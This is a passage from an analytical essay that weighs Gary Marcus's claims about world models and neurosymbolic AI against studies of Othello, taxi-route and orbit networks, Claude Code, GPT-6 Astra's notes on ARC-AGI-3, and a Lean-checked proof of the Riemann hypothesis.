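| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The network handled detours worse than the fall to 69% suggests. The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects only about a third of journeys, and the network must have failed on most of those. Marcus would predict this behaviour from a system with no map.

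Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by a network's directions. They started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

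But the incoherent map they used as their main illustration came from the network trained on random routes, and that network still handled detours almost perfectly. The networks that did well in the table were trained on more varied data than those that did badly. Good players and efficient drivers never visit most of the possible positions, so a network that learns only from them can predict well without telling those positions apart.

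### Orbits

A network might still have a model that helps with one task but not another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is simple to calculate from the masses and distances.

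The predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions.

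The main experiment was a hard test because a planet's mass barely affects its path, so the network had little chance of inferring the mass. The researchers also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network again produced a nonsensical law. The network may have learned something like Kepler's account, in which planets follow ellipses. That would be enough to predict an orbit but not to calculate a force.

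The 2025 study also qualifies the positive results from Othello. The researchers invented small tasks whose answers depended only on the position on the board, and gave each network 100 examples. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same position. The transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, was no better at this after training on Othello games than without that training. In a related experiment, another type of network learned to reproduce the board. It often got squares wrong, but in ways that didn't change which moves were legal, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a separate 2024 analysis that found Othello-GPT's board model to be fragmented.

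Othello-GPT therefore has an internal representation of the board that people can read and that it uses to choose legal moves, but networks like it don't readily use that representation for a new purpose. This is better evidence for Marcus's claim than an illegal chess move, because he thinks the point of a world model is that it can serve other purposes.

### From small networks to frontier models

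Reports of the taxi study often called its networks large language models, as Brodsky did in *How smart is machine intelligence?* for IBM. The networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only on directions. They are good evidence about what training a network to predict the next step can and cannot guarantee. The Othello and chess studies show that this training can produce a representation of the board that the network uses, so the method does not rule out a world model. The taxi and orbit studies show that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee a coherent one. We cannot infer from either result how often a frontier LLM, trained on far more varied material, forms a coherent world model. An LLM's training text also includes Newton's law, but that does not guarantee that the LLM can apply it.

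Vafa and colleagues ran one test on real LLMs in 2024. They gave clues about where three people were sitting in three seats, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the arrangement. They then gave it two sets of clues that were worded differently but meant the same thing, and asked whether further statements were possible. GPT-4's answers were consistent in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models was consistent in 53%. Marcus's definition requires a world model to be stable, and these models failed that requirement on a problem with six possible arrangements. The models are now at least two generations out of date, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how current systems would do.

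Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the positive results to larger networks by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one small network, but the new results are also limited to Othello.

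In March 2025, before Marcus's statement, Anthropic published evidence from a commercial LLM. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model used one represented fact to reach another, but this is a chain of two facts, and Marcus had asked for a full model that the system keeps up to date.

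No one has extracted a world model of anything as rich as a story or a city from a frontier LLM. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, acknowledged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

Marcus is still right that nobody can open an LLM and point to everything it has stored about a particular person. This is a limit on people's ability to read these networks, and it would exist whether the stored information formed a coherent model or disconnected fragments.

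## Whether symbolic tools and written models support Marcus

People can read a world model if an LLM writes it down as notes or as a program. Several prominent systems worked this way in 2026, and Marcus counted them as wins for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He has advocated this approach for about 25 years.

### Why Marcus wants symbols

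Marcus explained the need for symbols in his 2020 paper with a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. Given 0010, for example, it should output 0010. All its training examples are even, so they end in 0. After training, it correctly copies new even numbers, such as 1110, but when given 1111, it typically outputs 1110.

This network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple design in which each output digit has its own weights. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the network learned to output 0 there for any input. It had learned to copy the other digits, but this design can't extend that copying to the last one. Marcus reports that adding layers doesn't help.

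The rule f(x) = x works for odd and even numbers alike, because the variable *x* can stand for any number. Ordinary software consists largely of such rules, so a spreadsheet can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Marcus calls applying such rules symbol manipulation, and in 2020 he considered it the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably.

The example shows less than it seems to. The training pairs also fit the rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0", so the network's answer is consistent with all its training data. People prefer f(x) = x because they expect all the digits to work the same way, but nothing in this network's design favors that assumption. LLMs, unlike this network, have been trained on many odd numbers. Most are also transformers, which come closer to treating all digits the same way because they apply the same weights at every position in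 a text. What a transformer learns about copying one digit can therefore help with the next.

Marcus limits his claim to "certain sorts" of networks. He acknowledged that transformers had workarounds, but expected these to fail eventually unless something supplemented them. We can't tell from the copying network whether he was right about that.

### The 2020 programme

Rules over variables don't explain how a system could learn the rules in the first place. Marcus therefore wanted to combine symbols with neural networks, as the first of four steps:

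1. Build hybrid systems that can both learn from data and manipulate symbols.
2. Give them large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, starting from partly innate frameworks for time, space and causality.
3. Develop better tools for reasoning with that knowledge.
4. Develop ways for the systems to build and update cognitive models (world models) from what they read and see.

As an example of the second step, Marcus, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote general statements about containers, such as that two objects can't overlap in space. With enough of these, a robot might work out where water would leave a kettle with a hidden spout. But Marcus knew of no system that could learn such statements on its own.

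Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base Marcus admired, had the same problem on a larger scale. It had taken thousands of person-years since 1984. Marcus wrote that the payoff had "not been compelling" and that most people who knew of Cyc regarded it as a failure. Someone had to translate each problem into logic before Cyc could reason about it, and Marcus suspected that Cyc was brittle.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Belle and Marcus (2026) make the more modest claim that neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary", mainly because reliable answers about objects require world models, but not sufficient. They call the field a "broad church". In a footnote, they set aside the question of whether giving a network a Python interpreter counts in the same way as giving it a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.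 Much of the argument about the systems of 2026 depends on the answer.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools, keeps its notes and feeds results back to it. After its source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) that Claude Code was not a "pure LLM", his term for a language model working without symbolic tools. His main evidence was print.ts, a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points and if-then conditions nested 12 levels deep. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

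Programmers objected that this is ordinary software. Nearly every program contains if-then conditions, including the program that checks a user's password before they chat with an LLM. If such code makes a product neurosymbolic, LLM products have been neurosymbolic from the start. In Claude Code, the language model interprets the request, decides what to change and writes the new code.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the whole approach. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that use more computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. Scientific American reported that he told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He was talking about neurosymbolic AI in general, but his argument implies that better models will make many of the hand-written branches in a harness unnecessary.

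Marcus's claim is about what caused the improvement. To support it, he would need to compare the same model with and without the harness, and then an older model with a newer one in the same harness. His essay includes neither comparison, and the length of a file can't establish the cause.

In the same essay, Marcus argues more convincingly that an LLM that runs code relies on a symbolic system for an important part of the work. When Claude Code runs a program it has just written, the computer follows the instructions exactly, and any error message gives the model information that it didn't have to predict. This benefit of combining an LLM with a symbolic system doesn't depend on print.ts.

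### GPT-6 Astra's notes

The case from September 2026 is closer to what Marcus means by a world model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own. These are from a game called s5i5, in which the player adjusts coloured mechanisms:

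| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1… | The level, a rotation and the lengths of mechanisms |
| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | The position of the control for each operation |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | A plan, in order, for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 |

The notes have most of what Marcus's definition requires. They describe particular things and last from one turn to the next, and Astra can change the length of one mechanism without changing the rest. They are also explicit, so anyone who learns the shorthand can read them.

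Earlier in the year, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus had discussed a hybrid system that used far less energy than an LLM. He complained that it was purpose-built and said he wanted a general system that could induce whatever a particular occasion required. Astra did this, at least within small games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and manipulated symbolic world models. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

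ARC Prize tested Astra in two main setups. In the standard one, a model chooses which notes to carry forward. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), who writes about AI, quotes ARC Prize's results for it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's best score in each setup, from ARC Prize's own analysis, and the scores Mowshowitz quotes for the newer model:

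| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores complicate Marcus's reading. Astra did much worse when it had to rely on its readable notes than when it also kept a hidden record. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. The hidden record might contain the same kind of shorthand, but outsiders can't check. The gap shows that what a model can carry forward matters a great deal, but not that this information has to be symbolic.

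Astra doesn't seem to have succeeded by trial and error either, since in the adapted setup it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize cautions that its games are small and have fixed, closed-ended rules, so the results don't settle Marcus's question about robustness.

In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. It used a fourth program to detect errors in its model by comparing its predictions with what happened in the game.

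Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who debated Marcus in December 2019, could also claim these results as support. He bet that variants of deep learning would achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means from classical AI. Marcus wrote in 2020 that a successful network would be a victory for both neural networks and symbols if its components mapped onto symbol manipulation, and a defeat for symbols if none did. Astra's notes don't show which is the case, because they are its output and not its components. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

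### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies tight limits on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that they released no conventional paper, only source code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs by computer.

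In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 code files and confirmed that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently by other programmers, went through about 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. A person still has to confirm that the final theorems match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein explains why they do.

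In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, as a use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

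Marcus is right that the symbolic tools were essential. Nobody could check 17 million lines by hand, and mathlib supplied definitions and theorems to build on. But a proof checker only determines whether each step follows from what came before, so the idea for the proof has to come from somewhere else.

Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The argument required a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √*X* steps for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not a neutral witness to who did what, though the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on his account. If the account is right, the comparison with Deep Blue is poor, because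 Claude contributed mathematical ideas as well as computation.

Marcus also doubts that the method will spread, because mathlib is specific to mathematics and formal proof is difficult in most other fields. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more worrying view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI: the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself.

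The two men agree that it matters whether a task has a reliable test, but disagree about how many tasks have one. Many things that nobody can formally prove can still be tested. For example, an engineer can run a program or measure a chip's speed without anything like mathlib. Marcus's point about the library is a good reason to doubt that this exact method will work in medicine or business, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop at mathematics.

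### Has the model acquired a world model or borrowed one?

An LLM that depends on notes, programs or a proof checker has arguably only borrowed its world model. The blog post *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* takes this view, saying that the intelligence in such tools is "inherited from the people who designed the rules". This fairly describes mathlib, since Claude didn't have to discover the mathematics that people had put into it. But it doesn't fit Astra's notes, because Astra worked out what to write in the space the test software provided.

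Someone or something has to work out the contents of a world model, store them, and use them to draw conclusions. A notebook only stores them. A program can also draw conclusions, and a library like mathlib supplies some of the contents too, so each leaves less for the network to do.

In a game called wa30, for example, Astra recorded that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. To keep such notes correct, the network has to work out how each move changes the situation. A run of correct notes is therefore evidence that the network represents the game internally, at least briefly, as smaller networks do with Othello and chess.

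The network may still have no lasting record of its own. If Astra loses everything it has carried forward, it has to learn the game again, because playing doesn't change its weights. A person who loses a notebook, by contrast, usually remembers some of its contents. Marcus defines a world model as an *internal* representation, so he could say that Astra's notes don't count. But his argument is about whether people can rely on AI systems, and people use the network and its files together. By that standard, the system in these games had a world model that it had built itself.

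### Which of Marcus's claims the cases support

Marcus claimed in 2020 that robust AI would need symbol manipulation in its toolkit. Claude Code, the Riemann proof and the programs Astra wrote all support him. He deserves some credit, because prominent researchers had dismissed the idea. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the imaginary substance that physicists once thought carried light.

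The cases count against his account of how world models would arise. In the same paper, he wrote that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle". He also conjectured that no system could build rich cognitive models automatically without a hybrid architecture, rich prior knowledge and sophisticated reasoning techniques. In April 2026 he said that only the first of his four steps had happened. By September, Astra was doing a limited version of the fourth, and nobody had pointed to a hand-built framework of knowledge inside it. This doesn't prove that scaling alone was enough, since outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained Astra. The models in these cases are also far simpler than the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*.

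Critics accuse Marcus of shifting his claim to take credit for systems he didn't expect, which is partly unfair because his broad definition of hybrids predates Claude Code. His 2020 paper already counted Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids. But his view of tools has changed. In 2025 he treated them as a partial workaround for the faults of LLMs, and that December he was still saying that LLMs lack world models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). By April 2026, he was mainly crediting symbolic code for the success of an LLM product.

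Marcus also applies the definition unevenly. If conditional code in the harness makes Claude Code neurosymbolic, the version of ChatGPT that called Harry Shearer British was neurosymbolic too. He needs to show which part was responsible before he credits the symbolic code for a product's success or blames the LLM for its failure.

On this broad definition, nearly every AI product is "neurosymbolic", so the label predicts almost nothing. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a stricter definition that requires explicit symbols with defined operations. Merely calling a tool is not enough, because those operations must take a direct part in the system's training or reasoning, for example by executing or checking what the network produces.

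The Riemann proof clearly qualifies as neurosymbolic AI in the strict sense, because Lean checked every step. So do the programs Astra ran in PRO-LONG, and so does Claude Code when it runs and tests the code it has written. Astra's shorthand notes probably don't, since the network wrote them and read them back without a separate program executing or checking them. The notes, which Marcus found so vindicating, are therefore the weakest case for neurosymbolic AI in this sense, though they are the best evidence that an LLM can build a world model.

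The stricter definition also makes his claim testable. Researchers could remove the part of a system that executes or checks the network's output, keep the same LLM, and measure how much worse the system does. They could then test whether newer LLMs make up the loss without that part. The results would support Sutton if newer models keep closing the gap, and Marcus if it persists.
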